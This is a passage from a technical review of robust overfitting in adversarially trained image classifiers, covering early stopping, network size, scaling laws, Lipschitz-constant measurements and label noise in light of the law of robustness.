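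On photographs of water birds and land birds, adversarial training against lighting changes increased the robust error with fewer than 200 training images and reduced it with more. Adversarial training against motion blur increased the error with 20 images and reduced it with 50. Clarysse and colleagues report that the increases persisted with early stopping.

They also proved that this happens in a linear model without label noise. Suppose the first coordinate of each input is 6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the other 999 coordinates are standard Gaussian noise. The attacker can move the first coordinate by up to 4.5, which is never enough to change its sign. With 50 training examples, their formula gives a robust error of about 2% after ordinary training and about 31% after adversarial training.

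The attack leaves the first coordinate only 1.5 away from zero, so adversarial training makes less use of it. To separate the examples by a wide margin, the classifier relies more on the other coordinates, where random noise makes 50 examples easy to tell apart. This makes it less sensitive to the attack, but so much worse at classifying new inputs that it does worse overall.

The theorem describes a classifier at the end of training, so only the image experiments are relevant to early stopping. They used special attacks and sometimes only a few dozen images, and the harm disappeared with more data. Still, they show that stopping early can, in some cases, produce a less robust network than ordinary training would have.

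### Newer training methods and weight averaging

Robust overfitting has persisted since 2020. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) observed it again in standard adversarial training. But several newer methods reduce the difference between the best and final checkpoints.

One of them is BETA-AT, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) evaluates on CIFAR-10. In BETA-AT, the attacker optimizes directly for a wrong classification, which is a different objective from the trainer's. Its last checkpoint was about as robust as its best one, and clearly more robust than the last checkpoints of plain adversarial training, TRADES and a related method. But when checkpoints were chosen on validation data, BETA-AT was only about as robust as the others. Removing robust overfitting therefore made early stopping unnecessary but added little robustness.

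Another approach is weight averaging, which uses the average of the weights over many training steps or epochs instead of the weights from a single step. The two common versions are stochastic weight averaging, which averages a series of checkpoints, and an exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence. Averaging could help because it smooths out changes late in training that fit the weights to individual training images.

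*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) tests a related method that blends the weights after each epoch with those from the epoch before. With ResNet-18s on three datasets, the best and final checkpoints differed very little in robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the method's robust accuracy was 0.4, 2.0 and 2.2 points higher than the best results of four established methods. So blending weights can largely replace early stopping and may improve on it slightly, although this method differs from the two common kinds of averaging.

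Averaging also has to be fairly gentle. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a constant, moderately strong pull on the weights toward their running average ruined the training because it also undid useful changes. That work is about catastrophic overfitting in one-step training, so its results may not carry over to robust overfitting.

### Which images a stopped network has not learned

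A network stopped early still misclassifies many of its own training images under attack. Lee and Chung tested whether different networks misclassify the same images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each at the epoch where its robust accuracy peaked. All 60 ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. The number was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, and 1,559 for the largest, a 34-layer Wide ResNet.

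Lee and Chung argue that such images cause robust overfitting. If a network can't find features in these images that survive the attack, it memorizes their irrelevant details as training continues. They proved this for a simplified two-layer network whose weights can't represent the useful feature of some examples.

Their experiments with distillation, in which a student network imitates a teacher, are consistent with this. The student overfitted less when the teacher was an early checkpoint of the same architecture and more when the teacher was the last, overfitted checkpoint.

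Lee and Chung conclude that the cause is limited network capacity, not wrong labels, because larger networks had fewer such images. Every ResNet-18 failed on 5,217 images, and for at least 3,658 of these, at least one of the largest networks succeeded. This is some evidence against the strong reading, since the small networks had already been stopped at their best points. However, larger networks also fit their training sets faster, and may have memorized some of these images before their robust accuracy peaked. A better test is whether larger networks, each stopped at its best point, also have lower robust error on new images.

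## Experiments that vary the number of parameters

On CIFAR-10, larger networks are more robust on new images even when training stops at each network's best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues found this by training 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths on the same images, with the same schedule and an attack radius of 8/255 per pixel. If early stopping removed the need for very large models, the best checkpoints would be about equally robust at every width.

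### Early stopping at different widths

The width factor of a Wide ResNet multiplies the number of filters in its layers, so the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the factor. The table shows the network Rice and colleagues used for their main results and the widest one they could train on their hardware.

| Width factor | Parameters | Robust error, best | Robust error, final |
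|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 million | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 147 million | 41.8% | 48.8% |

The final checkpoint was clearly worse than the best one at every width. The best checkpoint itself kept improving as the networks got wider.

Early stopping reduced robust error more than adding parameters did. It lowered the narrower network's robust error by 8.2 points, whereas quadrupling the number of parameters lowered the final error by 2.6 points and the best error by 1.4. A ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, stopped at its best point, had a robust error of 46.7%, which was lower than that of the 147-million-parameter network trained to the end.

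That comparison doesn't show that early stopping can replace size, because only one of the two networks was stopped early. Early stopping helped networks of every size that Rice and colleagues tried, but when both networks in the comparison are stopped early, the larger one is ahead by 4.9 points.

Most of the advantage under attack that the Wide ResNet with a width factor of 10 had over the ResNet-18 came from classifying more images correctly in the first place. At their best checkpoints, the Wide ResNet had a clean error of 13.9% and the ResNet-18 had a clean error of 18.2%. Of the test images that each network classified correctly without an attack, the Wide ResNet still classified about 66% correctly under attack, and the ResNet-18 about 65%.

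A later comparison gives a cleaner test of the strong reading. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) expanded the training set with a million images from a diffusion model (a network that generates new images resembling those it learned from). They trained two sizes of Wide ResNet for the same number of epochs and chose checkpoints by robust accuracy on held-out images. The table gives robust errors under AutoAttack.

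| Dataset and attack radius | 37 million parameters | 267 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 36.7% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 64.4% | 61.3% |

The larger network did better in all three cases. Five repeated runs of the smaller one on CIFAR-10 differed by only about 0.1 points, so the 2.2-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Clean error on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.9 points, so most of the gain was in resisting the attack. The larger network has 70 layers instead of 28, and depth might matter separately from the number of parameters.

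These test errors are better evidence than Lee and Chung's finding that larger networks have fewer training images that every run misclassifies under attack. The number of images that every run classified correctly also fell, from 21,899 for ResNet-18s to 16,397 for the largest Wide ResNets. Runs of the large networks disagreed with one another more often, which by itself would lower both counts.

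### Double descent under adversarial training

In the sweep by Rice and colleagues, the robust error at the end of training fell, rose, and then fell again as the networks got wider, a pattern known as double descent. The second fall began at a width factor of about 5, or 9 million parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues had already seen the same pattern with Euclidean attacks of radius 0.5 and 1. They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 800 epochs, without early stopping. The robust test error had a prominent peak at intermediate widths even though they added no wrong labels. In ordinary training with the original labels, the test error of such networks only levelled off for a while as width increased.

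They explain the peak using what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. When this number is close to n, the network can fit the data in essentially only one way, and fitting a few misleading examples distorts its predictions elsewhere. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find a better one.

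Training for longer raises the effective complexity, so stopping early can keep a network from reaching the peak in test error. Nakkiran and colleagues found that double descent usually disappeared when they stopped ordinary training at the best point, although it remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, the best checkpoints also improved with width, without a peak. Early stopping so seems to remove the range of sizes in which a larger network does worse than a smaller one, but it does not remove the advantage of larger networks beyond that range.

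But the explanation doesn't fully fit adversarial training. Rice and colleagues observed the peak at widths where the networks were still far from fitting all the attacked training images. If n is the relevant number, something must make the peak occur at a smaller width than the explanation predicts.

The last descent roughly matches the law of robustness for networks that fit noise, since the lower bound on their Lipschitz constant L falls as the number of parameters p grows. But clean error also shows double descent, and the law doesn't predict clean error, so the pattern is weak evidence that the networks become smoother.

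The size at which networks become robust also depends on their activation function. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares Wide ResNets that use ReLU with others that use SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape. Double descent appeared only with ReLU. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 did as well as a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, which has about 14 times as many parameters. At large widths, the advantage of SiLU disappeared. The law gives the same bound for both kinds of network, apart from logarithmic factors, so it can't explain this difference.

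Varying the amount of data can produce a similar curve. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) proves that, for simple models and a moderately strong attacker, more training data can first lower the test loss, then raise it, and then lower it again. A sweep over network sizes may therefore look different with a different training set size.

### The comparison with MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke tested their law against an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of several sizes on MNIST. The robust error dropped from about 90% to about 10% near 200,000 parameters, and to about 5% near 3 million. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, nd is between 0.9 million and 9 million, which Bubeck and Sellke round to between 10⁶ and 10⁷. The old rule of one parameter per equation gives only tens of thousands of parameters.

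Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that the noise level of MNIST in this comparison is a guess, and that Mądry and colleagues measured robust error under pixel-limited attacks, not training error and L. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a small robust test error implies a small training error and a small L, and they believe a version of the law holds for pixel-limited attacks.

The effective dimension is also uncertain. A value slightly above 10 would make nd a little over 600,000. It depends partly on how spread out the data is. For isoperimetry, a sphere with a radius r below 1 behaves as if it had d/r² dimensions, so tightly clustered images have a higher effective dimension.

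The comparison also leaves out the factor (ε/σ)² in the parameter requirement. If the task had two classes and 2% of the labels were wrong, σ² would be about 0.08, and a network that fits every label with L = 1 would need only 8% of nd parameters, or about 70,000 to 700,000. The sharp drop near 200,000 falls inside this range instead of below it. But the theorem's constants are unknown in practice, so the better match may be a coincidence.

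A more basic problem is that the networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters had a robust error of 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten digits, so they had learned nothing that withstands the attack. The law concerns networks that overfit their data, but these had apparently underfitted it, so stopping them earlier could hardly have helped.

All of these networks were trained on the same 60,000 images. The comparison gives one robust error for each size and doesn't separate best from final checkpoints, so it can't show how much early stopping would have changed the curve. It does suggest that adversarial training needs a minimum network size to work at all, for reasons unrelated to memorizing noise.

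### The forecast for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke then applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, which they describe as 14 million images with about 200,000 pixel values each. Assuming that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values, they forecast that a good robust model would need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they raised the possibility that good ones were missing only because nobody had trained a large enough network.

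The forecast depends heavily on the effective dimension d and the number of images n. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, but their forecast corresponds to a dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. Most experiments on robust training use ImageNet-1K, a subset with 1.28 million images. The table shows nd for each combination of dimension and dataset, using 2,000 as a typical value from the 700 to 7,000 range.

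| Dimension | 14 million images | 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (every pixel value) | 2.8 trillion | 256 billion |
| 2,000 | 28 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 40 | 560 million | 51 million |

With 40 dimensions and 1.28 million images, the law requires 51 million parameters. Robust networks already had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters when Bubeck and Sellke made their forecast, so having too few parameters under the law could not explain the networks' errors. With 2,000 dimensions, even a billion parameters would be too few. Until someone can measure the dimension that matters for isoperimetry, no one can tell from the law which case applies.

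In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained an image model with a billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest earlier models trained this way. They used a dataset of about 1.3 billion images and captions from the web. On ImageNet-1K, with an attack radius of 4/255 per pixel, the model had a robust error of 29.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points below the previous record. It also improved on earlier results for Euclidean attacks by about 14 points, although it was trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

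To keep the compute manageable, they trained in two stages. The first, much longer stage used small images and weak one-step attacks, and the second used full-sized images and three-step attacks. The schedules fixed the number of training images in advance, so they did not test early stopping.

The result doesn't confirm the forecast, because the amount of data grew about a thousandfold while the model grew only fivefold. The model has fewer parameters than training images. Even if d were only 40, nd would be 52 billion, so relative to the law's requirement this model is smaller than an ordinary network trained on ImageNet-1K, yet it is far more robust. If the law's conditions hold for these images, the model can't have fitted the noise in its labels smoothly, but it may not have fitted that noise at all.

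### CIFAR-10 networks on both sides of the threshold

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is 154 million. A ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters has 7% of that, and the two Wide ResNets in the width sweep have 24% and 96%. If d is the number of pixel values, all the networks that Rice and colleagues trained on this dataset up to a width factor of 20 are below the threshold.

Most of these networks may be above the threshold if it is calculated from the data's effective dimension. An effective dimension of 40, the estimate for ImageNet, would put the threshold nd at 2 million parameters, which a Wide ResNet passes at a width factor between 2 and 3. The ResNet-18 would have over five times as many parameters as a smooth fit requires, and it falls below the threshold only if the effective dimension exceeds 220.

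The spread of the images could make up that difference. If images of one kind lie on a 40-dimensional surface with a radius of 0.4 instead of 1, they behave as if they had 40/0.4² = 250 dimensions, and the ResNet-18 would be slightly too small. Whether the network is large enough therefore depends on modest changes in the spread, which is unknown.

Robust overfitting appeared at every width in the sweep. If the threshold is near 2 million parameters, the sweep includes many networks for which the law permits a smooth fit, and they still overfitted. If it is near 154 million, the law may force every fully trained network in the sweep that fits below the noise level to be steep. But then robust overfitting should shrink markedly as the networks approach the threshold, and the widest one still lost 7.0 points between its best and final checkpoints.

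Network size seems to affect how soon overfitting becomes visible. When Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES on its original 100-epoch schedule, they saw no rise in robust error, but a Wide ResNet overfitted on the same schedule. They attribute the ResNet-18 result to the short schedule and the smaller network's limited capacity. On a longer schedule, both networks overfitted.

### Scaling laws when data grow with the model

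A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, its amount of data or the computation spent on training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, derived such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of Wide ResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images. For perfectly realistic images, one of their formulas has the form

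loss = A/pᵅ + B/nᵝ + E,

where p and n are the numbers of parameters and images, as before, and A, B, E, α and β are constants that they estimated from the runs. The first term falls as the model grows, the second falls as the data grow, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

Nearly all the networks in these runs were trained on each image only once. A network can't have memorized an image's label before training on it, so the average loss during such training is close to the loss on new images, which can't be below the noise level. These networks therefore avoid fitting the noise even without early stopping.

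Yet the loss still fell as the number of parameters grew. This is some of the strongest evidence against the strong reading, since it shows an advantage of size that does not depend on how much noise a network has memorized. Larger networks could do better because they represent the true pattern more accurately, or because they find features that remain useful under the attack.

As the amount of computation increased, the best strategy was to increase model size and data at roughly the same rate. With realistic artificial images, the best model size was proportional to computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images to computation to the power 0.52. With poor images, it was better to use more of the computation for a larger model.

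More training data can also replace some parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a model of half the optimal size reaches the same loss with about 10% more computation if it trains on about 2.2 times as many images. They also trained a network with 79 million parameters on more data than the previous record holder, which had 267 million. For the same computation, the smaller network had a robust error of 28.4%, compared with 29.3% for the larger one.

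In the law of robustness, n has the opposite effect, because more examples increase the number of parameters that a smooth model needs. The two are compatible because the law counts examples whose noise the model has fitted. Examples used only once in training help the model learn the pattern and give it little opportunity to fit noise.

Their most robust network had a robust error of 26.3% under AutoAttack and a clean error of 6.3%. It improved by almost 3 points on the previous best result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that compares published defences under standardized attacks. The network has roughly 365 million parameters and trained on about 300 million distinct artificial images, plus repeated copies of the original images. That is about one parameter per image, which is far below nd for this training set even with an effective dimension of 40.

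This supports part of Bubeck and Sellke's suggestion. Some of the most robust image classifiers have far fewer than nd parameters and became robust by training on so much data that they had little chance to memorize it. But these networks are still very large for CIFAR-10, and the scaling laws predict that smaller ones trained on the same images would be less robust.

### The limits of scale

Increasing model size and data does not seem to be enough to bring the robust error on CIFAR-10 close to zero. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that the error levels off near 10%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

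They suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels, so three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The average human error was 9.5%, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. With the help of GPT-4's answers, they judged 727 of the images invalid because the object was unrecognizable or the picture seemed to show something else. The study is small, but it suggests that an attack can itself create label noise, which neither a larger network nor earlier stopping would remove.

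Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improved adversarially trained networks less than ordinary ones. Over about six years, the best robust error on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 56% to 29%. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues could not exactly reproduce some leading methods, so part of the difference between published networks of different sizes may come from details of training.

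More data may be of limited use if the model stays the same size. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studies this in networks designed to keep their Lipschitz constant at or below 1. Adding artificial images improved every model in the study, but the gains eventually faded when the models did not grow. Longer training alone also had diminishing returns. The advantage of larger networks can't come from a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, because that limit is the same for all of them. Larger networks may be able to represent more complicated functions within it.

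The relation between size and robustness looks different in models that were not trained against attacks. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 existing image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Resistance to attacks such as random noise, masks and style changes grew with the logarithm of both model size and the amount of training data. But these attacks do not search for the worst perturbation within a small radius, and the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison provides little evidence about the parameter requirement.

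Adversarial training also seems to change how much size helps language models resist attacks. Among models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters trained on simple classification tasks using only clean text, larger ones tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak and some did worse than smaller ones. After adversarial training, robustness improved more clearly with size. The law of robustness doesn't apply directly here, because the attacker adds or replaces words or word fragments instead of moving an input by a small distance.

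## Measurements of smoothness across training and model size

A few studies have estimated the Lipschitz constant L, or a related quantity, while varying training length, network width or the share of wrong labels. Nearly all used ordinary training on clean inputs.

### Ways of estimating the Lipschitz constant

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Each piece belongs to one pattern of active and inactive neurons, and L is the slope of the steepest piece. The number of conceivable patterns doubles with every neuron, so nobody can check them all in a large network. Khromov and Singh (2023) point out in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that computing L exactly is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method works for every network unless P equals NP.

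The simplest upper bound on L multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If two layers each stretch by at most 3, L is at most 9. The true value is usually much lower, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most. This error compounds with depth. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the gap between Khromov and Singh's upper and lower bounds grew to about 40 orders of magnitude.

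Their lower bound on L is the length of the longest gradient at any training input. For a network with several outputs, it is the largest factor by which the matrix of derivatives at any training input stretches a small change in the input. L can be larger than this bound if the steepest point is not in the sample. In a toy problem with 45 training points in a square, the longest gradient at a training point had length 136. A search over a million points covering the whole square found one of length 144, and the upper bound on L was 389.

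No one can cover ImageNet's input space this way, so Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the largest gradients for a ResNet-18 and blended them in pairs. The gradients at the blends were less than twice as large as at the original images. This is good evidence that the lower bound is about right near real images, but it isn't evidence about the rest of the input space.

Other studies use averages. *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) argues for an average measure because L describes only the worst case. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, take the root mean square of the gradient lengths at the training inputs. von Berg and colleagues estimate the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. This distance doesn't change if all the outputs double.

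The law is a lower limit on L, so it constrains these measures differently:

| Measure | Relation to L | Does the law limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' stretch factors | At least L | Yes, because it can't be below L |
| Longest gradient at sampled inputs | At most L | No |
| Average gradient length | At most L | No |
| Average distance to the decision boundary | At least the average margin divided by L | Only through the separate law for classifiers |

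A large gradient at even one sampled input proves that a network is steep, but small gradients at all the sampled inputs would not contradict the law of robustness, because the network could be steep elsewhere.

### Gradients grow during training

Khromov and Singh trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons on MNIST1D, a small artificial dataset with 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each. The table shows two lower bounds on L from one run.

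| Epochs | Longest gradient at a training input | Steepest slope between two training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| 50,000 | 19.4 | 8.8 |

In the smaller network, the longest gradient grew by a factor of 63 over all of training, averaged over four runs. In the network with 65,536 neurons, it grew by a factor of 40. After the first 2,500 epochs, growth in the smaller network was roughly proportional to the square root of the number of epochs. The ResNet on ImageNet showed a similar rate of growth late in training.

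Stopping early therefore gives a network with smaller gradients. Part of the difference may come from the scale of the outputs, because larger outputs keep lowering the cross-entropy loss even after the network classifies every example correctly. But Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error, where the labels fix that scale, so scale can't be the whole explanation.

A network with smaller gradients is not necessarily more robust. When von Berg and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on MNIST until they reached 99% training accuracy, the narrowest needed up to seven epochs and the widest only two. Among the narrower networks, the average distance from the data to the decision boundary fell as width increased. When they trained every network for seven epochs, the distance rose with width throughout. They attribute the earlier decrease to the wider networks' shorter training,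 since further training increases the distance. Stopping sooner in the first few epochs can therefore leave the decision boundary closer to the data.

Gamba and colleagues tracked gradients over training in networks of 64 widths. They trained small convolutional networks for 500 epochs and ResNet-18s for 4,000 on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels randomly changed, using a fixed learning rate and no explicit regularization. The smallest networks that could fit every training label had about 76,000 parameters for the convolutional networks and 69,000 for the ResNets, not far above the number of training images.

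The average gradient grew in networks of every width, but the pattern depended on size:

- In networks too small to fit the data, both the training error and the average gradient soon levelled off.
- Networks just large enough to fit the data memorized it slowly. Their gradients kept growing for as long as their training error fell, and their test error got worse.
- Much larger networks fitted all the labels in fewer epochs, after which their gradients grew only slowly.

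Early stopping should therefore affect smoothness most in networks that are just large enough to memorize their training set. The gradients do have to grow somewhat, because a network that starts out nearly constant needs some slope to tell the classes apart. Test error fell quickly as the gradients grew during roughly the first 100 epochs for the convolutional networks and the first 400 for the ResNets.

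### Width and wrong labels

At the end of training, the average gradient in Gamba and colleagues' networks rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit the data, then fell as width increased further. The researchers found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, and when they measured gradients at test images or at random noise. The upper bound calculated from the layers' stretch factors also rose and then fell in this way.

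Khromov and Singh found this pattern in all three of their measures: the upper bound, the longest gradient and the average gradient. Their main experiment used convolutional networks with about 10,000 to 1.4 million parameters on CIFAR-100, with the classes merged into 20 groups. They trained each network until its parameters had almost stopped changing, for up to 15,000 epochs. The peak again came at the size where the networks could just fit the training set.

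The falling part of the curve is consistent with the law. Gamba and colleagues' convolutional networks that fit the data range from 76,000 to 1.56 million parameters, and over that range the law's lower limit on L falls by a factor of about 4.5. But because the law gives only a lower limit, it can't explain why training produces smoother solutions in wider networks. The law doesn't apply to the rising part wherever the networks are too small to fit the data below the noise level.

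Khromov and Singh also varied the label noise, training convolutional networks of 15 widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled, in steps of ten points. At a given width, the largest gradient norm first rose and then fell as more labels were shuffled. They explain the turning point with an extreme case in which coin tosses decide the labels. If the network is too small to memorize them, the best it can do is output zero everywhere, which is perfectly smooth. It becomes steep only if it has enough parameters to fit the noise.

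The turning point came at higher noise levels in wider networks. The widest networks also fitted completely random labels more smoothly than narrower ones, consistent with the law of robustness.

### Tests of the law in networks that fit their data

Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that for two-layer networks with k neurons, L must be at least of order √(n/k). They tested this on Gaussian inputs with a length of about 1, each labeled −1 or +1 with equal probability, so there was no pattern to learn. They trained ReLU networks on the squared error and kept those that reproduced every label after rounding and had a training error below a small threshold. For each of these networks, they drew 1,000 new random inputs and recorded the largest gradient norm.

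In the first experiment, n ranged from 100 to 2,000, the dimension d from about 50 to about n, and k from about 10 to about n. The threshold was 0.02. Across 906 networks, the longest gradient rose linearly with √(n/k), as the conjecture predicts.

The second experiment fixed n at 10,000, varied d from 10 to 5,000, and compared two network sizes with a threshold of 0.1. With one neuron per example, the longest gradient stayed roughly constant as d grew. With only 10n/d neurons (20 at d = 5,000), it grew in proportion to √d.

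The gradients were measured at random new inputs, so the small networks were steep at ordinary points, not just at a few exceptional ones. The experiments can't prove the conjecture, because training may have missed a smoother network of the same size. They also provide little evidence about early stopping, because with coin-toss labels, a network that outputs zero everywhere already has an error at the noise level.

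Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on real images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048. They also trained convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They required every network to reach at least 99% training accuracy, and left out the narrowest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 because it had not done so after 400 epochs.

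To estimate the distance to the decision boundary, they ran several Euclidean attacks on each test image at radii from 0.01 to 2 and recorded the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds. The average distance rose with width and then tended to level off, except in the eight-layer MNIST networks, whose training times differed. The average margin divided by an estimate of L behaved similarly. The trend also appeared in networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. The outputs of these networks jump between values, so they have no finite L and only the law for classifiers can apply to them.

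Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the distance levels off as the networks approach the best classifier they can represent, which has a fixed distance of its own. The limit of the attacks may also contribute, because the researchers recorded a distance of 2 when no attack succeeded on an image, even though the true distance could be larger. This happened mostly in the largest networks but affected fewer than 10% of images. The law doesn't predict levelling off at these sizes if every pixel value counts as a dimension, since the largest fully connected network on CIFAR-10 had roughly 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd.

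In a further test on artificial Gaussian data, the distance rose with network width and then levelled off when the inputs had a small variance. With a larger variance, which weakens the isoperimetry condition, the distance fell again in the widest networks. The benefit of width may therefore depend on the kind of data.

All of these networks were close to interpolation, so the results test whether larger networks can fit their data more smoothly, as one would expect from the law, but not whether a small network escapes the tradeoff if training stops at the noise level. Testing that would require measuring the same networks earlier in training, while their training error was still above the noise level.

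### Adversarially trained networks at the stopping point

No published study seems to have measured smoothness at both the best and final checkpoints of adversarially trained networks of several sizes. Such a study could show whether robust overfitting makes small networks steeper than large ones, and whether early stopping removes the difference. Existing evidence only partly addresses these questions.

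*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound on L for networks that fit their attacked training examples well. The bound grows with the attack radius and with the difficulty of the examples, measured by their average loss over training. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the loss on the hardest examples fell mainly late in training, while the robust test error was rising. Some of these examples were ambiguous or mislabeled. Together, the theorem and the experiment suggest that the network gets steeper during robust overfitting.

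There is also indirect evidence from flatness, which describes how little the loss changes when someone perturbs the network's weights. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that adversarially trained networks become much less flat during robust overfitting, so early stopping selects flatter ones. Flatness has a connection to smoothness because a small change to the first layer's weights can have the same effect on that layer as a small change to the input. Gamba and colleagues turned this into an inequality:

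average ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖/r)² · average ‖∇_θ f‖²

Here W₁ is the weight matrix of the first layer, ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and r is the length of the shortest training input. If small changes to a network's weights θ barely change its output, then small changes to its inputs x must also have little effect, unless ‖W₁‖ is large. This makes it plausible that early-stopped networks are smoother, but the result only bounds the average gradient at training inputs.

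*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) comes closest to the missing study. It tracks 34-layer Wide ResNets of several widths through TRADES training on CIFAR-10 and compares them at the epoch where each has its highest robust accuracy. Wider networks had lower perturbation stability at that point, meaning their predictions, correct or not, stayed the same under attack less often. The paper explains this theoretically, arguing that the slope near the data grows with width in very wide networks. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) likewise derives an upper bound on L that grows with width, for networks with independent Gaussian weights.

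Ordinary networks trained until they fit their data show the opposite pattern, with wider networks being smoother. Both results are compatible with the law, which implies an advantage for large networks only when they fit below the noise level. If the finding holds more generally, early stopping may remove the smoothness advantage that large networks have at the end of training. Stopped networks do not always follow this pattern, though. In the comparison by Wang, Pang and colleagues, the larger network was mainly better at resisting the attack.

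## Experiments that change label noise or the amount of data

If early stopping works because it keeps a network from fitting noise, robust overfitting should get worse with more label noise. It should fade when researchers correct the labels or supply more examples than the network can memorize. Researchers have tested each prediction, mostly on CIFAR-10.

### Wrong labels make nearby inputs vulnerable

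Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that memorizing wrong labels can ruin robustness whatever the size of the model. In a simple case of their theorem, the inputs fall into N balls of radius r. Each ball holds an equal share of the data and only one true class, and an annotator flips each label with probability η. Once there are (N/η)·log(N/δ) training examples, every ball contains at least one flipped label with probability at least 1 − δ. A model that fits all the labels misclassifies these mislabeled examples, and any new input is at most 2r away from one in the same ball. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 2r can therefore make the model misclassify every new input. For 100 balls and a tenth of the labels flipped, about 7,600 examples are enough for a probability of 95%.

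This result does not depend on the number of parameters. Fitting opposite labels within one ball also requires a Lipschitz constant L of at least 1/r. When the clusters are tight, extra parameters can't make interpolation smooth, and stopping early could help a network of any size.

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a similar effect in models that fit noise without losing accuracy on clean inputs. Fitting the noise makes their error under attack grow very large, even if the true function is smooth. Wang, Zhang and Arora's theorem that memorized noise does no harm assumes a small attack radius.

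Sanyal and colleagues also tracked the effect during ordinary training. They took one MNIST picture of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 copies with random pixel noise, and flipped some of the labels. After 20 iterations, the network classified the correctly labelled copies well but had not fitted the flipped labels. After 160 iterations, it had fitted them all, and an attacker could fool it on many more inputs. Most successful attacks moved an input close to a mislabelled training example in the network's internal representation. They conclude that early stopping can reduce vulnerability by preventing the network from memorizing noise. The experiment comes close to directly demonstrating the mechanism Bubeck and Sellke had in mind, although the task was artificial and the training was not adversarial.

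Random label flips may overstate the harm from real labelling mistakes. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem for uniformly random flips, but its experiments indicate that naturally occurring label errors harm robustness less.

Adversarial training makes a network somewhat less likely to fit wrong labels. When Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of the MNIST training images random labels, an ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. About 9,000 images had random labels, so the network still fitted almost nine tenths of them.

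They also found real labelling errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 that adversarially trained networks had not fitted. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they found the errors by looking through the images those networks got wrong. The networks also misclassified some correctly labelled images of unusual kinds, which are hard to tell from mislabelled ones during training.

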